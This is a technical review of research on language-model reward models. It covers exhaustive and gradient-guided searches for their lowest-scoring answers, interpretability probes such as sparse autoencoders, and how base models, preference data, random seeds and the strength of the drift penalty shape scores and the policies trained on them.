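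The goal of a remedy is less clear for dialect. Mire and colleagues warn that collecting more data in African American Language would not remove biases from pretraining. They also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Raising the scores of replies in the dialect might therefore produce chatbots that its speakers do not want. Ranking good and bad replies as accurately in the dialect as in standard English would be useful whether or not speakers want chatbots to use it.

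## Finding the worst longer answers and the features behind low scores

Real answers are often dozens or hundreds of tokens long, but exhaustive search is practical only for one-token answers. At a thousand answers a second, scoring all 256,000² (about 6.6 × 10¹⁰) two-token answers to one prompt would take about two years, and scoring all three-token answers would take more than 500,000 years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search, which scores only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

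### How the search works

The search adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm from research on attacking chatbots. It starts with a fixed-length string, such as "x x x", as the whole answer to a prompt, then repeats three steps.

1. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of small changes to each token's input embedding.
2. Use the gradient to choose single-token swaps that look likely to lower the score.
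3. Score the resulting strings with the reward model and keep the best one, which here means the lowest.

The gradient saves work because it provides a rough estimate for every possible swap at once. Let g be the gradient at one position, e_old the embedding of the token there now, and e_new the embedding of a possible replacement. Then

change in score ≈ g · (e_new − e_old).

This estimate takes far less computation than a forward pass, so the search can compare the whole vocabulary at every position. But the estimate is only reliable for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so step 3 checks the most promising swaps with real scores.

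Christian and colleagues found that the original algorithm tended to loop on strings of two to five tokens, so they added changes from a later version. The search never adds or removes a token, so each length needs its own run.

### The results for one model

The researchers ran the search only on R-Gem-2B. The table gives the lowest scores they found for short answers to the three one-word questions.

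| Question | Two tokens | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "Greatest thing ever" | −11.164 | −12.586 |
| "Best thing ever" | −11.289 | −12.383 |
| "Worst thing ever" | −11.922 | −12.539 |

Longer answers can score below −9.625, the one-token minimum for "greatest"; a three-token string scores about 3 points lower. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means people would choose the worst single token, which might be a racial slur, over the three-token string 95% of the time. This is hardly credible, since the three-token string is just a jumble of code.

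All three of the three-token strings contain "endphp", a piece of PHP code. Two consist entirely of code, and the third also includes the name of a religious group, as two of the two-token strings do.

For longer answers, the researchers dropped the words "in one word" and asked "What is the best thing ever?" The search started from a row of about 20 x's and found a string that scored −16.969. That string includes pieces of program code, markers that version-control software leaves in a file when two edits conflict, and fragments of typesetting commands. A low-scoring string for the "worst" question, at −15.961, contains part of a Chinese forum notice about who last edited a post.

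The scores −16.969 and −12.586 are not strictly comparable, because the prompts differ and each has its own free constant. The change in wording probably explains little of the gap, since the three-token minimums for the one-word questions all lie within about 0.2 of each other. Scoring the long string as an answer to the one-word question would settle this with one forward pass.

The second token lowers the minimum for "greatest" by about 1.5 and the third by about 1.4. If every further token lowered it by a similar amount, a 20-token answer would score around −37, far below anything the search found. Each extra token may lower the score less as an answer grows, or the search may miss the true minimum by more when answers are longer, because there are many more strings to consider.

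The search can miss the lowest-scoring answer. In another run on the "best" question, Christian and colleagues started from some of the model's highest-scoring single tokens, such as "LOVE" and "felicity". The search turned these into code fragments too, but stopped at −16.250, about 0.7 above the −16.969 reached in the other run. A run can thus end at a string that no single swap seems to improve, even though a quite different string scores lower. The run that reached −16.969 may have missed a lower score in the same way. Running the search on one-token answers, for which the true minimum is known, could show how often this happens.

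The strings are also unlike anything a chatbot would normally write. The same is true of the highest-scoring strings, including one ending in "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss" that scores 9.336. A policy in training would hardly ever produce such text, so the lowest-scoring *fluent* answers matter more in practice, and this search was not designed to find them. Results for one small model also don't show what the others would score lowest. R-Lla-3B has code at the bottom of its one-token list, and its worst longer answers might be quite different from this model's.

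### Editing one quality at a time

A search can find an answer with a very low score, but it doesn't explain the score. The obvious way to test whether a score depends on some quality of an answer is to change that quality and score the answer again. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) automates this test.

The method starts with a prompt and two answers, one of which the reward model scores higher. For each of 15 attributes, including harmlessness, correctness, clarity and verbosity, OpenAI's GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in the answers. It then rewrites the higher-scoring answer to be worse in that respect, or the lower-scoring one to be better. The reward model scores the new version against the other original answer. The share of pairs in which the ranking reverses shows how sensitive the model is to that attribute.

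Jiang and colleagues compared three small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Two have the same architecture and differ only in their training data. The newer of these is the only one of the three trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data. On harmlessness pairs, edits that made the better answer more harmful, or made it engage with a request it had avoided, often flipped the newer model's preference. The researchers also ranked the 15 attributes for each model by how often changing them flipped its preference. The newer model's ranking had a Kendall's tau of only 0.16 with the older one's. The rankings for the two models without harmlessness data were much more similar, with a tau of 0.68.

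This is stronger evidence than the contrast between R-Gem-2B and R-Lla-3B that harmlessness data affect what a reward model penalises, because those two models differ in both base model and data.

Some edits moved scores in the wrong direction. For a prompt about betting on dog fights, the newer model correctly scored an evasive answer above a helpful one. But its score for the evasive answer rose when GPT-4o made the answer disrespectful to the user or factually wrong. Adding details about how to spot a winning dog also raised the helpful answer's score. Two reward models with eight billion parameters scored disrespectful versions higher too.

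Jiang and colleagues tested ordinary pairs of answers, not the lowest-scoring ones. They found an edit to each answer that reversed the order of the two scores in 80% of helpfulness pairs and 69% of harmlessness pairs, but in only 33% of pairs from a dataset with much longer answers. Reversals would be less useful for studying the lowest-scoring answers, because a single edit is very unlikely to reverse scores that are 14 points apart, as they are for "LOVE" and the lowest tokens in R-Gem-2B. The size of the change in score, which the researchers also recorded, would be more informative. A lone token such as ".assertFalse" has nothing in it to edit, so the test would need full sentences that contain it.

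The method needs only the scores, so it works on models whose weights are private. Its main weakness is that an edit meant to change one quality can easily change several. Making an answer less polite may also make it shorter or more direct, and the score might change because of that instead.

### Splitting the internal state into features

A sparse autoencoder works from the inside of the reward model instead. The hidden state is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and a single number in it rarely has a clear meaning. The autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to describe this list, x, as a combination of a few features from a much larger catalogue. In a common version,

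z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) ) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b is a learned list of offsets. The list z has one entry per feature, and TopK sets all but the K largest entries to zero. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. People or a language model then read the texts in which a feature is active and give the feature a name such as "offensive tone".

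*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post, applies this to a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's data. The author took the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps, estimated each feature's effect on the score, and then removed the 300 most important features one at a time. Features for "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses lowered the score. For example, removing the "I don't know" feature raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

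Invented examples showed that these penalties could be crude. As a reply to a question about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored lower than an unrelated joke. An answer with a fake web address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. But removing the features, even several at once, closed only part of each gap, so something else in the network was also lowering these scores.

A commenter on the post then counted both phrases in the training data:

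| Text | Pairs with it only in the preferred answer (a) | Pairs with it only in the rejected answer (b) | log(a / b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | −1.6 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | −0.3 |

The last column uses the simplified formula applied to group names above, where a word changes the score by log(a / b). Web addresses fit the rejected-example explanation well, since they appear in only the rejected answer almost five times as often as in only the preferred one. "I don't know" fits less well, because removing its feature changed one score by 1.2. But that answer was among those the feature affected most, and the phrase may also occur with other faults, such as saying nothing useful. The author considers this reward model weak, so larger models may not have such blunt features.

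The names of features can mislead. In *SAFER* (2025), Shi, Xie and colleagues trained reward models from small versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then built a catalogue of 16,384 features and compared how active each feature was in preferred and rejected answers, using

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activity in the two sets, and C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o described the top feature as content that takes part in or promotes harm, explicit material or discrimination. One would expect to find this in rejected answers, but s is 0.59, so the feature is at least 3.9 times as active in the *preferred* ones.

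The feature may respond to answers that discuss harm to condemn it, in which case GPT-4o identified the subject correctly but not the attitude. GPT-4o and human raters gave most features the same score for relevance to safety, but that score doesn't show whether a feature responds to content that endorses harm or condemns it. The measure also describes where a feature is active and doesn't test whether the feature raises or lowers the reward score.

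Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid that last problem by building the autoencoder into the reward model. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 network, converts the hidden state into features, and computes the score directly from them:

r(x, y) = Σ zᵢ wᵢ.

The weight wᵢ therefore shows whether feature i raises or lowers the score. GPT-4o described one feature with a negative weight as harmful advice and another as derogatory or offensive language. The text that activates the second includes a joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. If a group name on its own activated the same feature, that would help explain why such names score low, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

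SARM's design does not seem to make its scoring worse. The largest SARM gets 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for S-Lla-8B-v0.2, one of the ten models in the exhaustive token search. The name of SARM's training dataset suggests that Skywork used the same data for S-Lla-8B-v0.2, so an exhaustive search on SARM could be especially useful. If the two models had similar lowest-scoring tokens, the feature weights would show exactly how each of SARM's low scores adds up. That explanation would apply only to SARM, though, because S-Lla-8B-v0.2 may reach similar scores in a different way.

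None of these studies examined the lowest-scoring tokens. An autoencoder trained on ordinary sentences may also reconstruct the hidden state poorly when the whole answer is a code fragment. Some features are unreliable even on ordinary text. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reward models often give contradictory preferences after rewording that preserves the meaning. The researchers suspect that the models depend too much on features that predict preferences well but change easily with the wording, and they use sparse autoencoders to isolate these features.

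*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the preference data instead. This can show which preferences a dataset contains, but not which of them a particular reward model learned.

### Testing for known qualities

If researchers already know which qualities they want to test for, a much simpler probe is enough. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, the researchers take answers that people have labelled, for example as harmful or harmless. They keep the reward model fixed and train a small linear classifier to predict the label from the model's hidden state at the last token. High accuracy means that the hidden state contains information about that quality.

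The classifier for R-Lla-8B, one of the models they tested, separated harmful from harmless answers 82.0% of the time. The other three reward models of that size, excluding the researchers' own baselines, reached between 83.2% and 90.9%. Neither this result nor R-Lla-8B's modest safety score on RewardBench is evidence that unusually strong harmlessness training put so many words for crimes at the bottom of its ranking.

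Results for some other qualities are harder to interpret. On complexity, nine of the 16 models score between 90.7% and 91.1%. Because these models are unrelated, the similar scores suggest that about 91% of the test answers have the same label, so a classifier could do equally well by always choosing it. The harmlessness results are more informative because accuracy ranges from 54.5% to 90.9%.

A more general problem is that a reward model's score may not depend on everything in its hidden state. The score is h · w, where h is the hidden state and w is the final layer's weights. The classifier uses the same h with different weights. If the two sets of weights point in unrelated directions, the hidden state could distinguish harmful from harmless answers perfectly without that difference affecting the score. Measuring the angle between the two sets of weights would show how much the difference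 affects the score.

Wang and colleagues also use the labelled answers to study individual scores. For each quality, they group the hidden states into clusters and find each cluster's centre. They then measure how far a new answer's hidden state is from every centre, and take closeness to a quality's centres as a sign that the score relies on that quality. A refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb, for example, was close to the harmlessness centres. Some answers were far from all the centres, which they interpret as a sign that the score depends on none of the six qualities.

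They did not try this on the lowest-scoring answers, where it might help separate the possible reasons for a low score. For example, slurs might be close to the centre for harmful answers, and ".assertFalse" might be close to the centre for incoherent answers. If both were far from every centre, we would learn little more than that a one-token answer is unusual.

The table compares these probes with exhaustive token search.

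| Probe | Answers covered | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive token search | Every one-token answer to a prompt | Scores | All longer answers, and the reason for a score |
| Gradient-guided search | Strings of a chosen length | Model weights, to compute gradients | Lower-scoring strings, fluent answers, and the reason for a score |
| Contrastive explanations | Pairs of ordinary answers | Scores, and a language model to write the edits | Attributes not on the list, and side effects of an edit |
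| Sparse autoencoder on an existing reward model | Any text, but tested mainly on ordinary answers | Hidden states | Influences that the features do not capture, and the true meaning of misnamed features |
| Sparse autoencoder built into a reward model (SARM) | Any text, but tested on ordinary answers | The means to train a new reward model | How existing reward models arrive at their scores |
| MRMBench | Ordinary answers with labels for six qualities | Hidden states and labelled answers | Other qualities, and whether the score uses what the classifier finds |

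## Why models trained on similar data differ

A preference dataset constrains a reward model's scores mainly for text that resembles the answers in it. Skywork, for example, trained S-Gem-27B on 81,973 preference pairs, whose answers average 527 tokens (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). One-token answers to a question about the greatest thing ever are very unlike anything in such a dataset, so the labels do little to determine their scores.

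A simplified reward model shows why. Suppose the hidden state h(x, y) of every answer is fixed and training adjusts only the weights w of the final layer, so that r(x, y) = w · h(x, y). One training step on a pair then changes the weights by

Δw = η · (1 − σ(g)) · ( h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ),

where g is the winner's score minus the loser's and η sets the size of the step. Every step moves w along the difference between a winning answer and a losing one. If winners and losers never differ in some direction, training never changes w in that direction, and its starting value remains. The hidden state for a slur may lie partly in such directions. Its score then depends partly on the starting weights and on where the base model places slurs in relation to ordinary answers. Training a full network changes the hidden states as well, which gives it even more ways to fit the same labels.

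This freedom can change the order of the answers, unlike the free constant c(x). Researchers call it underspecification when models do equally well on text like their training data but differ on other text. Model multiplicity is a broader term for models that perform equally well on a test but differ in their internal workings or individual predictions.

Where the labels don't determine a score, it could depend on the base model, the training loss, the exact mix of preference pairs, or chance.

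### Agency and communion

To find out how the rankings of the ten public reward models differ between base models, in 2026 Christian and colleagues used two dimensions from psychology, agency and communion, known as the Big Two. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with other people. Psychologists have published a dictionary of words for each dimension.

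On the positive versions of the 54 prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative versions.

The effect size (Cohen's d) was between 0.40 and 0.43. If both sets of ranks followed a bell curve, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random rank from the higher set would exceed one from the lower set about 61% of the time. The difference is clear, but the two families overlap a great deal.

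The Llama-based models favor agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens include an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models. R-Lla-3B, for example, ranks "freedom" first and "LOVE" fourth.

The model families also differ on other values. Under positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the care result clearly reversed under negative prompts, so the other four results are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

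The sample has only ten models, and their size largely coincides with their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based models has more than eight billion. A difference between large and small models could therefore look like a difference between Gemma and Llama. R-Gem-2B and R-Lla-3B are evidence against this explanation, because they are similar in size and come from the same developer, yet R-Gem-2B ranks "LOVE" first and R-Lla-3B ranks "freedom" first.

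### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already exist in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities that Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) gave to 82 Big Two nouns. Under positive prompts, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. Both differences reversed under negative prompts. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions both showed this pattern, so the difference does not come only from how Google and Meta turned their models into chatbots.

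The researchers also compared the language models as if one were the result of training the other with a reward model. This is possible because of a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let π₁ be the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

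where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + c(x),

where c(x) = β · log Z(x) is the familiar free constant. Nobody trained Gemma into Llama, but this formula gives the reward function that would have done so. The researchers call it an implicit reward, and they can rank every shared token by it, just as they do with an ordinary reward model.

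Tokens that neither model would ever produce dominate the raw log ratio, which is why the researchers weighted it by average probability. With p for a token's probability under Gemma and q for its probability under Llama, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

A token with a probability of 50% under Gemma and 1% under Llama gets about −1.0. A token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a trillion under Llama gets about −0.000000003.

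To check that the mixture-weighted log-ratio detects real changes in values, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to answer the positive prompts with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They compared the altered model with the original using eight measures. The log-ratio was one of the two that best recovered the ten words when the chat format differed from the one used in training. Another advantage is that swapping the two models only reverses the ranking.

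The table compares Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) with three sizes of Gemma 2 on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. A positive value means that Llama favours the word.

| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.504 | −0.386 |
| 9 billion parameters | 0.830 | −0.620 |
| 27 billion parameters | 1.294 | −0.644 |

Among about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" has the highest value in all three comparisons. "Love" has the lowest in two, and in the third only the asterisks for bold type are lower. The researchers also compared seven Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with the three Gemmas. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations, so the result is very unlikely to be specific to one model.

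The gap between the two words generally grows with the size of either model. Christian and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models differ more in their values. But the gap could also grow if larger models concentrate more of their probability on a single favourite answer, because the measure gives more weight to probable tokens. The lists also don't divide as cleanly as the two words suggest. The tokens Llama favours most include "Friend" and "Har", which presumably begin the communion words "Friendship" and "Harmony".

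### Training two base models on the same data

Language models and reward models show similar patterns, which suggests that reward models inherit them from the language models they are built on, but public reward models differ in too many other ways to be sure. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, using the same data, settings and standard Bradley–Terry loss for both. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them.

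Two of the models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, were trained on version 0.2 of Skywork's dataset, which has about 77,000 preference pairs. On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based model did. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578.

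Individual words moved in the rankings as one would expect if the preference data were making the models more alike. The Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

The models made two passes through the data, so by step 4,789 they had seen every pair once. The gap stopped narrowing at about step 4,000, shortly before the new pairs ran out. The plateau may therefore reflect the amount of data (77,000 pairs) rather than a limit on what preference training can achieve. The rest of the ranking had not fully settled. At step 4,000, Kendall's tau with the final ranking was about 0.75 for the Llama-based model and 0.85 for the Gemma-based one, so roughly 12% and 7% of token pairs were not yet in their final order.

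More data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama further. The researchers trained other models on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The choice of dataset had little effect on the gap, but it took about 100,000 pairs or more to reduce it.

That threshold is only a rough guide. It comes from one prompt and apparently a single run in each setting, with a fixed random seed, so how much the gap would vary by chance is unknown. LoRA may also preserve more of the base model than full training would, so a developer who trained all the weights might need fewer pairs. The experiments did not test this.

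The threshold did not hold for a third base model. When Christian and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5, the reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. The gap between it and the other two models did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and if anything grew. It was still present at 106,000 pairs. The researchers present this work as exploratory, but it shows that enough data to close the gap between one pair of base models may not be enough for another.

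Murthy and colleagues (2026), cited by Christian and colleagues, provide some independent support for the pattern over time. They tracked trade-offs between values in language models during training on human feedback, and also found that the gaps between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without closing.

### Does this extend to the lowest-scoring tokens?

The results so far concern words about values, not slurs or code, so it is only an inference that base models also determine which tokens score lowest. The inference is plausible because the preference pairs contain even less evidence about ".assertFalse" than about "freedom".

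A small piece of direct evidence comes from the appendix of the 2026 study. Christian and colleagues list the five lowest-scoring tokens for each model they trained on the Skywork data. At the end of training, these were:

| Base model | Five lowest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Rare characters, including two Tibetan signs and three codes with no standard character |
| Llama 3.2 | Program code and web markup, such as "_configs" |
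| Qwen2.5 | Rare characters from the Korean, Arabic and Ethiopic scripts |

The three models learned from the same pairs with the same settings, so apart from chance, differences between the base models must explain most of this contrast. Those differences include vocabulary. Some of the characters that rank last for Gemma may not be single tokens in Llama's vocabulary, in which case the Llama-based model could not have ranked them. The researchers have published the checkpoints, so anyone could repeat the ranking with only the shared tokens.

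The public model R-Lla-3B was also built from Llama 3.2, and its lowest-scoring tokens are also mostly code. Two developers got this kind of result from the same base model, which suggests that the code is at least partly inherited. Another public model, R-Gem-2B, has the same base model as the Gemma-based model in the table, but its lowest-scoring tokens are mostly words for violence, with no rare characters. The base model cannot explain that difference. It could come from R-Gem-2B's much larger set of preference data, which probably included extra safety comparisons, or from its different training loss.

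The rare characters also fit the idea of rarely trained tokens better than R-Lla-3B's common code fragments do.

### A loss that preserves the base model

The training loss could affect how much a reward model inherits from its base model. R-Gem-2B, R-Lla-3B and R-Lla-8B are Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs), a design that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024. A GRM keeps the base model's output layer and adds a regulariser, a term in the loss that preserves the hidden states' ability to generate text. This is meant to stop training on a limited set of preferences from damaging what the base model has already learned.

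Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based GRMs on agency and communion, even though these models had learned from more than 630,000 preference pairs, about six times the number that had mitigated the gap in models the researchers trained themselves. They consider it conceivable that the regulariser that protects the GRMs' hidden states also protects the base model's values along with its knowledge, but say more targeted experiments are needed to understand how the regulariser and the base model interact.

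The researchers are right to be cautious, because the GRMs differ from their own models in several ways besides the loss. The developer trained the GRMs in two stages, applied the regulariser only in the first, and used a different mixture of pairs from the controlled experiments. Christian and colleagues describe the Gemma-based and Llama-based GRMs as having the same preference data, but the models' first-stage datasets apparently differed, so the data could explain part of the gap between them.

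The loss alone also cannot explain what these models score lowest. All three GRMs use the same loss, but one scores code lowest, while the other two score words for violence and crime lowest. At most, the regulariser could preserve differences that already existed. To test that, a developer could train two base models on the same pairs, with and without the regulariser, and check whether the two models differ more with it.

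### Preference data and the two Skywork versions

Developers who use the "same" data often use different versions of it, and a dataset's name says little about where its judgements came from. The original Skywork dataset combines pairs from four sources, as Liu and colleagues describe:

| Source | Pairs | Basis for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4's judgements |
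| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human ratings |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Human labels of harm and refusal |

ArmoRM, a Llama-based reward model and one of the ten public models, supplied the judgements for 73% of the pairs, and only 17% use human labels. Llama models also generated all the answers in the Magpie pairs. A Gemma-based reward model trained on these data therefore learns largely from a Llama-based reward model's judgements of Llama's answers.

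A base model can affect a reward model's scores through the labels as well as the weights. A developer who starts from Gemma inherits associations from Gemma through the weights, and perhaps some of Llama's through the labels. In the controlled experiment, the labels could have pulled the Gemma-based model towards Llama's values, but they cannot explain the whole result, because the Llama-based model moved towards communion at the same time.

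WildGuardMix, the safety part of the dataset, makes up 8% of the pairs. For harmful prompts, Liu and colleagues marked the refusal as better than the answer that complied, and for harmless prompts they did the reverse. They focused on adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look dangerous, because an early version of their reward model already handled plainer prompts well. The answers in these pairs average 350 tokens, so a reward model that gives "murderers" a very low score after this training has extrapolated from long answers to a single word, partly through the base model's associations with that word.

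For version 0.2, Skywork cut the dataset by about 6%, to about 77,000 pairs. The lowest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based model changed a good deal between versions. In the lists that Christian and colleagues published in 2025, only five of the twenty lowest tokens in the full vocabulary are the same word or fragment in both versions. Nine of twenty match when the lists include only tokens that Gemma and Llama share.

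The scores themselves changed even more. On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the average score for shared tokens rose from −30.4 in the first version to −9.3 in version 0.2. The free constant could account for that rise, but not for the fall in standard deviation from about 3.5 to 1.0, because adding a constant doesn't change the spread. Version 0.2 is therefore much less confident about most pairs of tokens.

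The 6% cut in the data probably doesn't explain all the differences between the two versions. Skywork may also have changed the training settings, and training the same model twice would have produced some differences by itself. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that data revisions have a large effect. Skywork has published its datasets, so researchers could test this by retraining on both versions with identical settings and several random seeds.

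The work on group terms gives better evidence that the content of preference data matters. When Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on the same Reddit data from seven base models, all came to favour similar openings, although the base models had started with different preferences. Underdetermination can reconcile this result with the lasting influence of Gemma and Llama, because a base model's preferences can persist where the training data do not settle the scores. In the Reddit data, winning and losing comments may have differed often in ways related to how people describe themselves, so the labels overrode the base model. Few pairs in a general dataset would be relevant to whether freedom is greater than love, so more of the base model's influence survived. The low scores for group names could come from the data if those names are common in rejected answers, or from the base model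 if they are rare in both chosen and rejected answers.

### Chance

Random numbers set a neural network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Researchers control these random numbers with a number called a seed. If two reward models are trained identically except for their seeds, any difference between them is due to chance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this at Google in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the seed, which also determined the sample of text each copy saw. They trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, giving 25 for each task and size. The largest had three billion parameters. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and, with data from Anthropic, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies.

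The free constant makes scores from separately trained models hard to compare, so the training loss included a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This fixes the constant without favouring either answer.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, but they disagreed much more about how to score new answers from a language model. For the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness, with standard deviations below one percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. This disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because random choices would differ 94% of the time and some of the 16 answers were probably about equally good.

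The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. An answer that one reward model ranked first got noticeably lower scores from models with a different pretraining run than from models that shared its run, and larger models did not close this gap. Reward models also disagreed more as the policy being trained moved away from the kind of text in the preference data. One would expect these results if the base model determines whatever the preference labels do not. Base models from different companies, with different training text and vocabularies, have far more room to diverge than these copies of T5, which differed only in their seeds.

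The experiment is old, and its models are small by current standards. It also used answers that a language model would plausibly write, so it does not measure how much seeds affect the lowest-scoring tokens. Later research has mostly tried to use the variation. *Helping or Herding?* proposes combining several reward models into an ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews alternatives that need less computation, including ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layers, and single models made by averaging the weights of several others. Ensembles that share a network lose the differences in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

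Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that every reward model in an ensemble made, even though the models were trained with different seeds. They point out that models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

### Which causes have the best evidence

Of the possible causes, the base model has the strongest and most varied evidence. The difference between Gemma and Llama appears in public reward models, in the probabilities of the language models behind them, and in reward models trained on identical data. A random seed could explain a difference between two models, but it is very unlikely to produce the same result in 21 comparisons across two families.

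Preference data are the second source of difference. Training on more preference pairs reduced the influence of the base model in a controlled experiment, and changing the source of the pairs reversed some preferences about group terms. Comparing the Skywork versions adds little evidence, because too much besides the data may have changed between them.

Chance ranks third, even though Eisenstein and colleagues had the cleanest design, because their results show that random seeds matter but not how much they matter for today's larger reward models. The training loss ranks last because the only evidence for it comes from a comparison in which the data also differed.

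For the lowest-scoring tokens, it is less certain whether the base model or the preference data matters more. Reward models trained on the same Skywork pairs scored code lowest when built on Llama and rare characters lowest when built on Gemma, which suggests that the base model matters. But two reward models built on the same small Gemma have entirely different lowest-scoring tokens, which suggests that the preference data or the loss matters. Scoring a fixed list of slurs, code fragments and rare characters with every published checkpoint would take little compute and begin to separate these causes.

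## What low scores do to a language model trained on them

An odd or unfair low score matters mainly if it changes what a policy writes. That depends on both the score and how likely the policy already was to give the answer.

### The formula for the trained policy

The formula from which Christian and colleagues derived implicit rewards in 2026 also shows what a given set of scores does to a policy. In slightly different notation, the best possible policy is

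π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp( β · r(x, y) ) / Z(x).

Here π_base is the language model before this training, Z(x) has the same role as before, and β is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for drift. This β is the inverse of the earlier one, which was the strength of the penalty. The free constant c(x) has no effect because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount.

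Dividing the formula for a low-scoring answer by the formula for a high-scoring one removes Z(x) and leaves the odds between them:

π(low) / π(high) = [ π_base(low) / π_base(high) ] · exp( −β · gap ).

R-Gem-2B scores "LOVE" 14.187 higher than the three lowest tokens. At β = 0.1, the odds of a low token against "LOVE" fall by a factor of exp(1.4187), or about 4. At β = 1, they fall by a factor of exp(14.187), or about 1.4 million. The same scores can therefore have a mild or overwhelming effect depending on β, which is not part of the reward model.

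The effect of β also depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. The one-token scores of S-Gem-27B have a standard deviation of about 3.5, compared with 0.18 for L-Lla-8B, so a typical gap between scores is about 19 times as large in the exponent for S-Gem-27B. Some developers rescale the scores to avoid this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) rescaled them so that the scores of the starting model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

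The formula describes the result of perfect training. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the policy learns only from the answers it samples.

### Why the lowest scores might hardly matter

Suppose a language model has a one-in-a-billion chance of answering the "greatest thing ever" question with a bare slur. A low score can at most reduce that chance to zero, so no user would notice whether the score was −5 or −9.6. But if a reward model scored an equally unlikely answer 14 points above the usual ones, that answer's probability at β = 1 could rise to about one in 800.

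The reward model would also probably never score an answer that rare during training, because a policy that wrote a million answers to the question would have about a 0.1% chance of producing it.

Christian and colleagues say the positive skew they found in 2025 may be appropriate, because training seeks the highest expected reward and so a reward model's ability to distinguish among good answers matters most. When they discuss effects on policies in 2026, they also look at the ten highest-scoring tokens. They infer these effects from the scores and did not train a policy to check them.

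The argument seems right for code fragments. A chatbot that would never give ".assertFalse" as an answer should not be affected by whether the fragment scores −11.43 or −8.

### Penalties inside ordinary sentences

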